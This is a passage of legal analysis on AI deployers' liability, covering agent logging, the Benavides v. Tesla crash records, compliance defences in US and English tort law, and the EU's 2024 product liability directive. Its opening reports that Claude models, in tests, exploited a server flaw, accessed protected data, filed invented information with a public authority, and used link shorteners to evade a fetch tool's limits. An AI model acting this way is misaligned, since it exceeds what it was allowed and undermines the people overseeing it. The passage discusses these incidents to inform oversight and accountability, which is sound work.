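Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes how Claude models, during tests and internal use, took actions on real websites that Anthropic had not intended. Some of the sites were run by US government agencies. The models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, accessed data protected by a token or fee, and used link-shortening services to get round limits in a page-fetching tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

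In the link-shortening cases, each logged request may look like an ordinary use of a permitted tool, so a reviewer who checks the entries one at a time could pass them all. In the form case, Anthropic's instructions barred the model from signing in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving personal details or making destructive submissions, but they did not ban forms as such. The model then sent invented information to a public authority, and on a literal reading it may have stayed inside its written limits. A list of permitted actions, with everything else forbidden, would have settled whether the submission was allowed, though such lists are harder to write for an open-ended task. Anthropic thinks that clearer targets and permissions might have prevented some of the failures, and adds that people give agents vague tasks every day.

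That submission also went unnoticed for 72 days. It happened on 18 July, and Anthropic found it in its own test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the authority learned of it only when Anthropic got in touch in October, and then found the entry in its own records, marked as spam. One of the four earlier security-test incidents dated from January 2026, and Anthropic identified it in August.

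So a deployer cannot rely on the absence of an alarm to prove that its agent stayed within limits. The evidence existed throughout those 72 days, but nobody had read it. Deleting logs after 30 days would not be unusual, and a company that did so would have had nothing left to find. Anthropic was better placed than most to find the evidence because it had built the model, run it and kept the transcripts. A bank that rents an agent may have only a list of its outputs, with none of the model's reasoning.

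The evidence trail is longer when agents create other agents. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) imagine a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent launches several others, which copy protected material in bulk. The user's instruction was lawful, and a log of only that instruction and the finished report would not show the copying. Mukherjee and Chang want courts to map the links between people, organisations and systems after the event, and to examine each system's goals, predictive abilities and safeguards. Such a map needs a record for every agent in the chain, including which one launched it and with what permissions.

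The logs also have to be kept where the agent can't alter or delete them. Anthropic reports that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions in the four security-test incidents, but a court would be right to ask whether it could have.

### The crash records in Benavides v. Tesla

The fullest recent example of logs being used in court comes from a case about a car crash. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. He dropped his phone, reached down for it, drove through a T-junction and hit a parked car. The collision killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

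The records described in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) showed that Autopilot's cruise control capped the speed at 45 miles an hour on such a road. McGee had overridden the cap with the accelerator and reached 62, and 66 seconds before the impact the car had alerted him that the cruise control would not brake. The car detected the stop sign, the road's edge, a pedestrian and the parked car, but it gave no audible alert about them and did not brake. Autopilot shut itself off about 1.65 seconds before the crash. In three months of ownership, McGee had collected 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and continued using Autopilot.

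The owner's manual said that Autosteer, Autopilot's steering function, was only for highways and limited-access roads with a fully attentive driver. By that standard the car was outside its envelope, but Tesla's software let drivers switch the system on there anyway. Tesla argued that with this level of automation the driver decides when to use it. The plaintiffs replied that Tesla could have confined it to the right roads, and Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) suggests that the jury agreed. The jury found Tesla 33% liable, and the award came to $243 million including punitive damages. Proof that the driver had left the envelope did not clear Tesla, which had set the limit but not enforced it. A hospital that lets children's X-rays into an adult queue could face the same argument.

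Even with a full record, the parties disagreed over whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the emergency brake. A video made from the car's data showed it detecting a vehicle at about 170 feet and a pedestrian at 116, distances a car covers in 1.9 and 1.3 seconds at 62 miles an hour. Tesla's lawyer said the video proved that an attentive driver would have had time to react, while the plaintiffs' lawyer said it showed that the car had failed to warn McGee the road was ending.

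The plaintiffs nearly went to trial without the data. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that the car uploaded its crash file to Tesla almost at once and marked its own copy for deletion. Tesla told the plaintiffs that it could not find the file. In 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol, and a hacker working for them recovered the file from a forensic copy. He had objected to switching the computer on because it might have updated itself and overwritten the evidence. Tesla then acknowledged that the file had been on its servers all along.

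Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla's appeal was pending in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports Tesla in the case. Juries don't give reasons, so nobody can say how much the logs influenced the verdict. Thadani and Siddiqui quote a person familiar with Tesla's thinking who believed the dispute over access to the data had probably weighed heavily in the verdict.

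### Who should bear the burden

In a 2023 California trial over another fatal Tesla crash, the company argued that there was no evidence the driver, Micah Lee, had activated Autopilot. The jury found for Tesla (Fortune, 2023). Tesla also said that Lee had been drinking, so the lack of evidence about Autopilot may not have decided the case. But because the claimants had to prove a defect in Autopilot, any doubt about whether Lee had activated it weakened their case.

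A deployer that raises conformity as a defence should have to prove it, including every fact in the table that its envelope makes relevant. The deployer chose the system and could have kept the records, while the patient could do neither. The 23 strikeouts gave the plaintiffs an argument they would have lacked if Tesla had recorded nothing, so a deployer that notices this may monitor less. Keeping fewer records would no longer be an advantage if a gap in them defeated the defence.

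The usual American remedy for missing records is weaker than that. In the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Judge Bloom found Tesla negligent in failing to locate the crash file and made it pay the plaintiffs' costs. She refused to enter judgment against Tesla or to treat the defect as proved, because those sanctions require wilful misconduct or bad faith and the plaintiffs had the data three months before trial. That was reasonable on the facts, but the plaintiffs had the data only because the police still had the computers. Otherwise, they would have had to prove bad faith about a file they had never seen. Courts do sometimes find wilful misconduct. Electrek reports that in October 2025 another Florida judge sanctioned Tesla in a separate wrongful-death case, but only after it had wilfully disregarded two orders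 to hand over data and documents. Claimants also cannot count on recovering the data themselves, since the hacker says that Tesla now controls access so tightly that he could not repeat the recovery. The EU's new product liability rules let courts order disclosure, which helps only if the record still exists.

The strongest objection is that the hospital may not control the missing record, and it seems harsh to hold it liable because the provider kept no copy of the version that read D's X-ray. But the hospital could have insisted on version records before it signed the contract, and D could not. In a claim against the provider, a court could presume that the update changed the result. A provider that had kept both versions could rebut this in an afternoon by running the X-ray through both.

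Any such presumption should cover only the fact that the missing record would have proved. If the hospital cannot show which scanner took A's X-ray, the court should assume that the certificate did not cover that scanner. The hospital then loses this defence, but it may still win the case. The same would happen to a small clinic that lost its logs in a flood. Losing the defence is bearable where conformity is only evidence, but much more serious where it would have been a complete defence.

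## Compliance as evidence of care in US and English tort law

If the hospital has complete records and can prove that A's X-ray was inside the certified limits, that proof would help it in most American and English courts but would not decide the case. Judges settled on this approach in disputes about railway crossings, tugboats and hip implants, and it is also the starting point for AI deployers.

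### The default rule

*Tort Law in the Age of Statutes* (Geistfeld, 2014) traces the American rule to an 1892 US Supreme Court decision about a railway crossing accident. The railroad had taken the precautions that a statute required, but the Court held that legislators could not decide in advance what ordinary care would mean at every crossing, and left the question to the jury.

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, later wrote the rule into its Restatements, which summarise US common law and which many courts follow. Under section 288C of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), a defendant who complied with a statute or regulation can still be negligent if a reasonable person would have taken additional precautions. Similarly, under section 4 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a jury may consider compliance when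 deciding whether a product was defective, but may still find that it was.

Breaking a safety rule has a much stronger effect than complying with one. Under section 14 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (2010), someone who violates a statute without excuse is negligent if the statute was designed to prevent the type of accident that occurred and to protect people like the victim. Lawyers call this negligence per se.

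In the 1980s, tort reformers complained that courts relied on regulators' rules to condemn those who broke them but not to clear those who complied. A 1991 study for the American Law Institute argued for a stronger compliance defence because regulators have specialist knowledge and consider the whole field, whereas a jury considers one accident. Geistfeld replies that most safety rules are only minimums. If a rule requires fences at least a metre high, a half-metre fence shows carelessness, but a one-metre fence next to a school may still be too low.

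Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, expect courts to treat AI developers' compliance with regulation as they typically treat compliance elsewhere, as necessary but not sufficient, unless a legislature decides otherwise. They urge legislatures to be careful about making compliance sufficient, because regulators may fall behind a fast-moving technology, know less than the companies they regulate and come under the industry's influence. They leave deployers to later work, but the concern about regulators' knowledge seems even stronger there, because a regulator that struggles to follow a few developers will know very little about how each hospital has set up its queue.

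### When a rule settles the question

Geistfeld explains the idea of a minimum with algebra. A careful person takes a precaution when its burden, B, is less than the harm it is expected to prevent, PL (the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss). Suppose an activity creates two risks, PL₁ and PL₂, and regulators considered only the first. They required a precaution with burden B₁ because B₁ < PL₁. A court can accept that calculation and still find that reasonable care required a more burdensome precaution, B₂, because B₂ < PL₁ + PL₂.

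The hospital's 2% limit has this structure. It covers how often the software misreads an X-ray, but A's injury also depended on how long the misread X-ray waited for a radiologist, which the hospital controls through staffing. A court could accept that 2% was a sensible limit and still ask why an X-ray marked normal on Friday evening had to wait until Monday.

Compliance can be conclusive. A comment to section 4 of the *Restatement (Third)* says that a court may treat a complying product as not defective when the standard is recent, addresses the specific issue in the case, and came out of a full, fair and thorough process that drew on substantial expertise. Geistfeld thinks courts should go further and always accept the regulators' decision if they weighed every relevant risk and considered the precaution the claimant says was missing.

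Suppose a public authority considered requiring hospitals to recheck every X-ray that a triage system marks as normal. It estimated that, for a hospital with eight misses a year at an average loss of $50,000 each, rechecking would prevent $400,000 of harm and cost $600,000, so it decided against the requirement. On Geistfeld's account, A could not then win by arguing that the hospital should have rechecked them all, because A would be asking the court to redo a calculation the authority had already done.

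But Geistfeld identifies three ways the authority's calculation can go out of date. Someone might develop a second program that does the rechecking for $100,000. The cost of radiologists' time might fall. Or people might learn that the misses do more harm than the authority assumed, say $900,000 a year. In each case the hospital would lose its complete defence, and the jury would again have to decide what reasonable care required.

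The defendant has to prove that the regulators covered everything, and Geistfeld thinks this will usually be difficult. Even in medicines, one of the most heavily regulated American industries, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cannot thoroughly examine every aspect of every product. One of its subcommittees concluded in 2007 that the agency had serious scientific deficiencies.

AI certificates are even further from meeting these conditions. Both Restatement rules concern statutes and regulations, so if the provider chose the 2% figure itself, a court has no regulator to defer to. It would probably treat the certificate as a company's or an industry's own standard, and American courts have been sceptical of such standards for almost a century.

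### Custom and the state of the art

In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the Second Circuit held two tugs unseaworthy because they lacked proper radio receivers, even though tug companies generally left crews to bring their own radios. In March 1928, the tugs were each towing three coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank one barge from each tow. The weather bureau had broadcast a warning the evening before the storm. Four other tows had already taken shelter after the morning forecast. Judge Learned Hand accepted that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but added that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

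The barges lost in *The T.J. Hooper* sank because they leaked and their pumps failed, in a gale that sound barges should have survived. The tugs' owner could therefore argue that it had asked of the barges only what fit barges could do. Judge Hand replied that a master should not put his tow to every test that a fit vessel would survive, and the court held the tugs and the barges jointly liable to the cargo owners. A deployer can likewise be careless in using a system within its certified limits, even where the provider is also at fault because the system did not perform as certified.

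American lawyers often confuse custom with the state-of-the-art defence, the argument that nobody could have discovered or avoided the danger with the knowledge or technology of the time. The hospital could in principle make either argument, and could also rely on compliance or on conformity in use.

| Argument | What the hospital would have to show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Custom | Other hospitals use the triage system in the same way | They may all be careless |
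| State of the art | Nobody could then have known of the problem, or fixed it at a tolerable cost | Fails if a practical check existed |
| Compliance | It met every public rule on using such systems | The rules may be minimums, or concern a different risk |
| Conformity in use | The system and the hospital were within the certified limits | The limits may not cover the hospital's own conduct |

Texas courts admit evidence about the state of the art. In May 1973 Samuel Bailey was thrown from his fishing boat when it hit a submerged tree stump, and the propeller killed him. His family argued that the boat should have had a kill switch, a cord attached to the driver that cuts the engine if he falls out. The seller replied that no such switch was on the market when it sold the boat that March. One inventor had applied for a patent in January 1973 but kept the idea to himself until he obtained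 it the following year. In *Boatland of Houston, Inc. v. Bailey* (1980), Justice McGee held for the Texas Supreme Court that this evidence was properly put to the jury. He distinguished custom, which is what an industry does, from the state of the art, which is the scientific knowledge, cost and practicality that limit what it could do. The court upheld the jury's finding of no defect. McGee added in a footnote that such evidence is not a defence in itself, so the jury weighs it with everything else. A dissenting judge objected that a shop's inability to buy the switch was irrelevant if the manufacturer could have fitted one, and that manufacturers could otherwise set their own standard of liability.

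The New Jersey Supreme Court rejected the defence two years later in *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1982). Workers with asbestos diseases had sued manufacturers that sold insulation without warnings. The manufacturers said that until the 1960s nobody knew small concentrations of asbestos were dangerous. The workers disputed this, but the court assumed it was true and still struck out the defence. Strict liability depends on the product's safety, and the product was no safer because nobody knew of the danger. The manufacturers had conceded that they would be liable for a danger only a genius could have found, and the court saw no reason to treat an undiscoverable danger differently. Justice Albin (2020) explains in *Arthur G. Whelan v. Armstrong International, Inc* that the decision was meant to spread the cost of injuries over everyone who makes and buys the products, encourage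 safety research, and avoid excusing manufacturers whose own lack of research left the danger unknown.

*Beshada* now has limited influence. In 1984 the New Jersey Supreme Court confined it to its own circumstances in *Feldman v Lederle*, a case about an antibiotic that discoloured children's teeth. Under *Feldman*, a drug company is liable for failing to warn only of dangers it knew or should have known about, though it has the burden of proving that the information wasn't reasonably available. Albin still relied on *Beshada* in 2020, but in an asbestos case.

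*Beshada* poses less risk to a hospital than to a provider, because patients will usually sue the hospital in negligence, where what it could have known still matters.

### States that give compliance more weight, or less

Some legislatures have strengthened the defence. Colorado has a rebuttable presumption that a product is not defective if it met federal or state safety rules. Texas has had a more detailed presumption since 2003. Under the text on Casemine's *Tex. Civ. Prac. & Rem. Code § 82.008*, a court presumes that a manufacturer or seller is not liable for a design that met mandatory federal safety standards governing the risk that caused the harm. According to FindLaw's *Texas Civil Practice and Remedies Code § 82.008*, a claimant can rebut the presumption by proving either that the standards were inadequate to protect the public from unreasonable risks, or that the manufacturer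 withheld relevant information from the government or misrepresented it. The presumption does not cover manufacturing flaws.

The leading case on such a presumption is *Am. Honda Motor Co. v. Milburn*. In November 2015 Sarah Milburn was riding in an Uber, a 2011 Honda Odyssey, when it rolled over in a collision and left her paralysed. The van's third-row middle seat belt had to be attached to the ceiling at one end and clipped into a detachable anchor. A jury found the belt's design defective, and the judgment came to nearly $26 million. The Texas Supreme Court reversed it by seven votes to two in June 2024 (Elliott, 2024). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), which had filed a brief asking the court to set a high bar for claimants, summarises the ruling as holding that proof of a design defect is not enough on its own to rebut the presumption.

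In *American Honda Motor Co., Inc. v. Sarah Milburn*, Justice Devine and one colleague dissented because the legislature had made the presumption rebuttable and left juries to decide whether federal standards protect Texans adequately. Justice Blacklock and another colleague voted for Honda but agreed with the dissent on that point. So four of the nine justices thought juries should make the final decision on whether the federal standard was adequate, and a claimant with better evidence about the standard itself might still win.

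The presumption also applies only if the rule governs the risk that caused the harm. Milburn argued that the federal standard did not cover the danger that a van's owner would leave the belt unattached to the ceiling, but the court disagreed, according to the Southeast Texas Record. Kia had lost on this issue ten years earlier in a case about an airbag that failed to deploy, according to TCJL (2023), a Texas group that campaigns for limits on lawsuits. The federal rule required cars to have airbags but did not govern the risk of a defect that stopped them from working, so Kia could not use the presumption.

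None of this would help the hospital, because the statute covers only manufacturers and sellers, and only for mandatory federal standards. Uber and the van's owner and driver were in a position more like the hospital's. Southeast Texas Record's *Texas Supreme Court to review $26M judgment against Honda* reported that they had settled with Milburn before the case against Honda went ahead.

Michigan had the strongest version. A 1995 statute barred most product liability claims over a drug if the FDA had approved it and the company had complied with the terms of the approval, unless the company had deceived or bribed the agency. The legislature repealed that immunity in 2023, effective February 2024. Michigan still has a rebuttable presumption, similar to the Texas one, for products that meet government standards.

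Pennsylvania's Supreme Court, by contrast, excluded compliance evidence from strict product liability trials entirely in an opinion by Justice Mundy (December 2023). Wittlin, in *Evidence of Compliance*, notes that only a few states take this position, and complains that courts often don't explain properly what compliance evidence is relevant to. The same certificate could therefore have very different effects for a provider in Pennsylvania and in Texas. The effect would vary less for a hospital sued in negligence, because the hospital's own conduct is always the issue.

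### The English approach

English judges also treat compliance as evidence, and have tended to give it more weight. The best-known case is *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016). The steel stem of Mr Wilkes's artificial hip broke about three years after surgeons fitted it, and he sued the manufacturer under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. Mr Justice Hickinbottom found that the stem was not defective. He said that safety is relative and no medical product is free of risk, so a court can weigh a product's benefits against its risks. Meeting regulatory standards was not an automatic defence, but it can be powerful evidence that a product was as safe as people were entitled to expect if the manufacturer followed detailed rules on its design, manufacture and marketing.

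A hospital could rely on the reasoning in *Wilkes* only in part. The case concerned a manufacturer under a statute that probably doesn't cover pure software, and the manufacturer's compliance carried weight because the rules were so extensive. A certificate that covers one error rate on three scanners would deserve less weight.

*Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011) is more useful for deployers because it concerned an organisation's use of machines that others had made. Workers in knitting factories claimed for hearing loss after years in noise of between 85 and 90 decibels. An official code of practice from 1972 had treated 90 as the limit. By three votes to two, the UK Supreme Court held that an ordinary employer could rely on the code until the late 1980s. But it left in place the trial judge's finding that two larger companies understood the risk better and should have acted about five years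 earlier. An employer could therefore stay within the official limit and still be negligent because of what it knew.

The Bolam test for professionals gives more weight to common practice than Hand did. But since *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), a judge may reject a body of professional opinion that does not withstand logical analysis. Bolam fits a radiologist's reading of an image better than a manager's decision to leave X-rays unread over a weekend, so it might protect a hospital's doctors more than its administration.

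### What a careful deployer has to do

A claimant suing a deployer in negligence will usually criticise its choice of system, how it configured or supervised the system, or its decision to continue after warning signs. Using the system within its certified envelope helps the deployer answer each of these criticisms to a different degree.

Compliance is most useful for showing that a deployer chose its system carefully. A hospital that bought a system with a published error rate, tested by outsiders, has good evidence of this. The evidence is weaker if the test patients were unlike its own, or if it never asked how many small collapses the test included. Relying on somebody else's approved design can be reasonable, but a jury may still have to decide whether it was. The New Mexico Supreme Court considered a claim about an apartment balcony built in 1982, when the building code allowed gaps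 of up to nine inches between guardrail posts. The balcony's gaps were just under that limit. The defendant bought the building in 1994, after newer editions of the code had come out. The trial judge refused to treat the owner as automatically negligent. Although the building complied with the old code, the jury still had to decide whether the owner was negligent in the ordinary sense, and it found that the owner was not.

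A deployer's choice of settings is harder to defend with a certificate. Suppose the envelope allows a range of alarm thresholds, and a hospital chooses the least sensitive one so that radiologists get fewer alerts. The system then operates inside the envelope for every X-ray, but the hospital still has to explain its choice. It may have a good explanation if staff were ignoring alerts because there were too many.

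The certificate often does not cover supervision, as with the weekend wait. If the envelope does include a supervision rule, such as a 24-hour limit for opening X-rays marked normal, following it is good evidence that the hospital took care with an ordinary patient. It is weaker evidence if the patient came back six hours later struggling to breathe.

Conformity helps least when a deployer keeps using a system after warning signs, because the testers issued the certificate before the signs appeared. The system can also stay within its limit and still have the weakness that staff complain about. Suppose 60 of the hospital's 400 collapsed lungs a year are small ones, and the system misses six of those and two of the other 340. It has missed eight in 400, which is exactly the permitted 2%, but it has missed one in ten of the small ones and fewer than one in 100 of the rest. A radiologist who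 reported that pattern would be right, and the hospital could not answer by pointing to the average. It could have suspended the system, or rechecked the X-rays of patients with sudden chest pain, which would cost much less than rechecking everyone's.

It is fair not to treat a single complaint as proof of carelessness under this standard, because every system produces complaints and a hospital that abandoned a useful tool at the first one would harm more patients than it saved. But that doesn't excuse a hospital that received complaints for months and never counted the misses.

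### What follows for the four patients

A would do better to focus on the months of complaints and the delay before a radiologist looked, which the certificate does not cover, than on the 2%. If a public authority chose that figure after a thorough process, a court may well accept it, and even if the provider chose it, A needs expert evidence that it was too high. To win on the complaints or the delay, A must still prove that a careful hospital would have found the collapse in time. Herbosch compares this kind of problem to medical malpractice cases, where it is often uncertain how much earlier or better treatment would have helped.

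B, the 15-year-old, can rely on the fact that the hospital was outside the envelope. If no statute requires hospitals to keep such systems within their certified limits, the departure is only evidence of negligence, though van der Merwe and colleagues say that courts generally treat failure to follow safety standards as strong evidence. If a statute does require it, an American court could find negligence per se, subject to the excuses in section 15 of the *Restatement (3d) on Torts*. These include having taken reasonable care to comply and having had no reason to know the facts that made the rule apply. A hospital that copied a wrong birth date from an ambulance form might be excused. A hospital whose software accepted 1 January 1900 without a query probably would not be, since that date made a teenager more than 100 years old.

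In C's case, the hospital might argue that nobody then knew the scanner's new software would affect the triage system, and that no other hospital checked for it. The argument from custom fails if the court follows *The T.J. Hooper*. The argument from the state of the art is not much stronger, because the hospital didn't need to foresee the exact effect. It only had to notice that the software had changed and ask the provider whether that mattered, a check that was available at little cost, like the radio receivers in *The T.J. Hooper*.

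D's claim depends on what the hospital knew about the update. If the provider announced it and the hospital never asked whether anyone had tested the new version, D has a reasonable case. If the provider changed the system without telling anybody, the hospital may have operated outside the certified envelope without being careless, and D would have to sue the provider instead. In England, an NHS trust might still be liable for the provider's carelessness if a court accepts that the trust's non-delegable duty covers AI.

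## Compliance and state-of-the-art defences in EU product liability

A patient who cannot prove that the hospital was careless may still have a claim against the company that made the triage system. In the EU, that claim does not depend on carelessness, and the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) extends it to software. The directive replaces one from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. As first published, it applied only to products released after 9 December, while the old rules covered only those released before 9 December, so neither would have covered a product released on the day itself. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, published in May 2026, corrected the date.

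Proof of compliance rarely relieves a defendant of liability under EU product liability rules, and most deployers aren't liable under them. Both points matter to the hospital because patients will seek from it whatever they can't recover from the provider. Suppose the hospital is in Germany and the provider releases the system there in 2027.

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), as adopted, confirms in its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before its articles) that software is a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and that an AI provider counts as a manufacturer. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used solely for work, and loss of private data. Purely financial loss is not covered, so if the bank's agent pays the wrong account, the customer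 gets no compensation under these rules.

Information is not a product. In written evidence to the German parliament on the new rules, *Schriftliche Stellungnahme*, law professor Gerhard Wagner (2026) explains that a chatbot's grossly wrong medical advice would not lead to product liability even if it damaged somebody's health. A triage provider might try the same argument about the label "normal". It looks weak, because the software itself sends the X-ray to the back of the queue, and the delay causes the harm whether or not anybody believes the label.

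### What counts as a defect

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that EU or national law requires. Courts assess that expectation from the standpoint of the public at large, not the particular patient. They must consider all the circumstances, including nine that the article lists. One is the safety requirements that apply to the product, so the provider can present its compliance to the court. But the court must also consider reasonably foreseeable use, the foreseeable effects of other products used alongside it and, for a product meant to prevent damage, its failure to do so. The recitals give a smoke alarm as an example of such a product, and a system meant to get urgent X-rays read sooner is arguably another.

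Stating a system's limits does not settle what safety people may expect from it. According to the European Union's recitals, a manufacturer cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect, and some misuse is foreseeable, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. So the provider can't determine what patient A is entitled to expect by printing "misses up to 2%" in instructions that A never saw, although the figure may help a court decide what such a system can reasonably achieve. Equally, A can't prove that the system is defective merely by showing that a competitor's misses only 1%, because the existence of a better product is not enough.

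### What breach proves and compliance doesn't

The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Article 10 eases this with a set of rebuttable presumptions.

| What a party shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence that it had to disclose | Defect |
| The product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect |
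| An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage | Defect |
| The product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both |
| The product met every mandatory safety requirement | Nothing |

The first row depends on Article 9. A claimant who has shown that the claim is plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, as far as necessary and proportionate. The defendant may have to compile new documents from its data and present them in an understandable form. Courts can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who sees a file. The presumption for non-disclosure requires no proof of bad faith, unlike the sanctions that Judge Bloom refused to impose on Tesla. But Article 9 covers only evidence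 at the defendant's disposal, so a file deleted long before the claim may fall outside it. National law governs disclosure by third parties, which include the hospital, with its scanner records and login times, if A sues only the provider.

The fifth row is likely to matter most for AI. The recitals give machine learning as an example of complex technology. A claimant has to argue that proof is excessively difficult, but doesn't have to prove the difficulty or explain how the system works. The claimant must then show only that a defect or the causal link is likely.

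Wagner points out that the drafters gave a breach of safety law two incompatible effects. Under Article 7, a product that lacks the safety required by law is defective. Under Article 10, the court only presumes that the product is defective, and the provider can prove otherwise. Wagner thinks the EU's Court of Justice will have to choose between them. Either choice leaves part of the text with little or no purpose, because the presumption is unnecessary if a breach is itself a defect, and Article 7's reference to legally required safety adds little if a breach only raises a presumption. The choice could decide the case for a provider that broke a rule but can show that its system was as safe as if it had complied.

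Neither article presumes that a compliant product is free of defects. Providers might fairly complain about this asymmetry, since breaking a rule suggests a defect. But most safety rules are minimums, so Geistfeld's answer to the American reformers applies here too. A presumption in the provider's favour would also matter mainly when proof was excessively difficult, so it would hurt the claimants Article 10 is meant to help. A provider facing a presumption of defect can still use good test results to rebut it.

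Member states can't add a stronger compliance defence. Article 3 rules out national provisions stricter or more lenient than the Directive's, except where the Directive allows them, and Article 15 forbids national law or contracts to limit liability towards the injured person. A certificate-based safe harbour for providers, or even a cap on what they pay, would conflict with both articles.

### When a legal requirement causes the defect

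Article 11 lists the exemptions from liability, all of which the defendant must prove. One exempts a manufacturer if the defect "is due to compliance of the product with legal requirements". This is narrower than a general compliance defence. According to the recitals, compliance must have been precisely the reason for the defect, so it isn't enough to show that a defective product complied.

Suppose that a regulation fixed the triage system's alarm threshold to limit false alarms, and that A's X-ray scored just below it. The provider could argue that the law caused the miss, because a lower threshold would have been illegal. The provider couldn't make that argument about a rule that the system may miss at most 2% of collapsed lungs, because that rule doesn't require any misses. If the provider set the 2% limit itself, there was no legal requirement to comply with.

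An authority that writes operating envelopes should therefore distinguish between capping failures and mandating a design. A provider that stays under a cap on failures is still liable for a defect, but if the authority mandates a design and that design causes the defect, the loss can fall on the patient.

### Defects that nobody could have discovered

The other exemption likely to matter for AI is the EU's state-of-the-art defence in Article 11(1)(e). A manufacturer escapes liability entirely if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, whereas a jury in Texas would treat the state of the art only as evidence.

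The leading judgment on the similar exemption in the 1985 directive is the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997). Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 made the exemption depend on whether "a producer of products of the same description" might be expected to have discovered the defect. The European Commission sued, arguing that this wording allowed producers to rely on their industry's standard precautions and turned strict liability into negligence. The court agreed that the test is objective. The producer's own knowledge and its industry's usual practices are irrelevant. The producer must show that even the most advanced knowledge of the time would not have revealed the defect, and the court presumes that the producer was informed of that knowledge.

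The Commission still lost because the British Act put the burden of proof on the producer, British courts had to interpret the Act in line with the directive, and the Commission had cited no judgment that failed to do so. A commentary by the British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL) reports the view that the Commission should have waited until a British court had applied the Act.

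The judges also required that the knowledge must have been accessible at the time, which helps producers. They left national courts to resolve difficulties in interpreting "accessible". A published study of missed small collapses would surely count as accessible. Complaints that the hospital's radiologists sent only to their own managers might not, although the provider would struggle to explain why it had never asked its customers about misses.

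A certificate is poor evidence for the state-of-the-art defence because it shows that accepted tests did not reveal the fault, while the defence applies only if no accessible method could have revealed it. A provider would have to explain why testers elsewhere would also have missed the fault with better methods or more varied X-rays.

Article 11(1)(e) of the new Directive also extends the period for assessing the state of the art. Under the old rule, only the date of the product's release mattered. The new rule adds the time during which the product remains within the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer that can still supply software updates has control. The article joins the two periods with "or", so a provider might claim that it can choose the earlier one. That reading is hard to defend because the recital on this exemption refers only to the period of control. The German bill,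 the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), is clearer. For a product that stays under the manufacturer's control, it sets the relevant moment as when the product leaves that control. If a cloud system that the provider updates every month injures a patient, that moment has not yet arrived, so everything learned since the release counts.

German experience suggests that the exemption will rarely succeed. Wagner knows of no case in 40 years in which a manufacturer escaped liability through it. Part of the reason is that courts judge a product by the safety that people could expect at the relevant time. A product isn't defective for lacking safety technology invented later, so the manufacturer doesn't need the exemption in such cases. The Federal Court of Justice also refuses to apply it to manufacturing defects, even those that no available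 quality control could have caught.

Under Article 18, member states can remove the exemption. They may keep existing opt-outs if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. A new opt-out must cover only specific categories of product, serve the public interest and be proportionate, and the state must normally wait up to six months for the Commission's opinion. Germany already has an opt-out for products containing genetically modified organisms that were marketed under an official approval, so approval in that field comes with stricter liability. A state could try to do the same for high-risk AI, but Wagner sees no good reason to add categories and thinks any such rule should cover every manufacturer.

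### A known error rate with no known cause

An AI provider may know that its system misses 2% of collapsed lungs without knowing which ones it will miss, or why. If the most advanced science can't explain the errors, the provider might argue that each error was undiscoverable.

That argument wrongly equates a defect with its cause. Article 11(1)(e) concerns whether anyone could discover the defectiveness, and a test report recording a 2% miss rate shows that someone did. The German cases on manufacturing defects support the same conclusion. A bottling plant that knows a few bottles in every million leave with invisible cracks is liable when one explodes, even if it has no means of finding the cracked ones.

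The provider could reply that a missed lung case is not a manufacturing defect, because the system worked exactly as designed. But it would then have to argue that the design weakness was undiscoverable, and its own figures prove otherwise. Its better argument is that a 2% miss rate is not a defect because nobody is entitled to expect a lower one. That may well be right for some systems, but it is an argument about defectiveness under Article 7, not about the exemption.

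Weaknesses hidden inside an average are harder cases. The hospital's system, for example, missed one small collapse in ten. Anyone with the X-rays could have tested it on 100 small collapses, and the test would be expected to produce about ten misses, compared with two at the published rate. The exemption should fail for such a weakness because it could have been discovered, even if nobody had noticed it.

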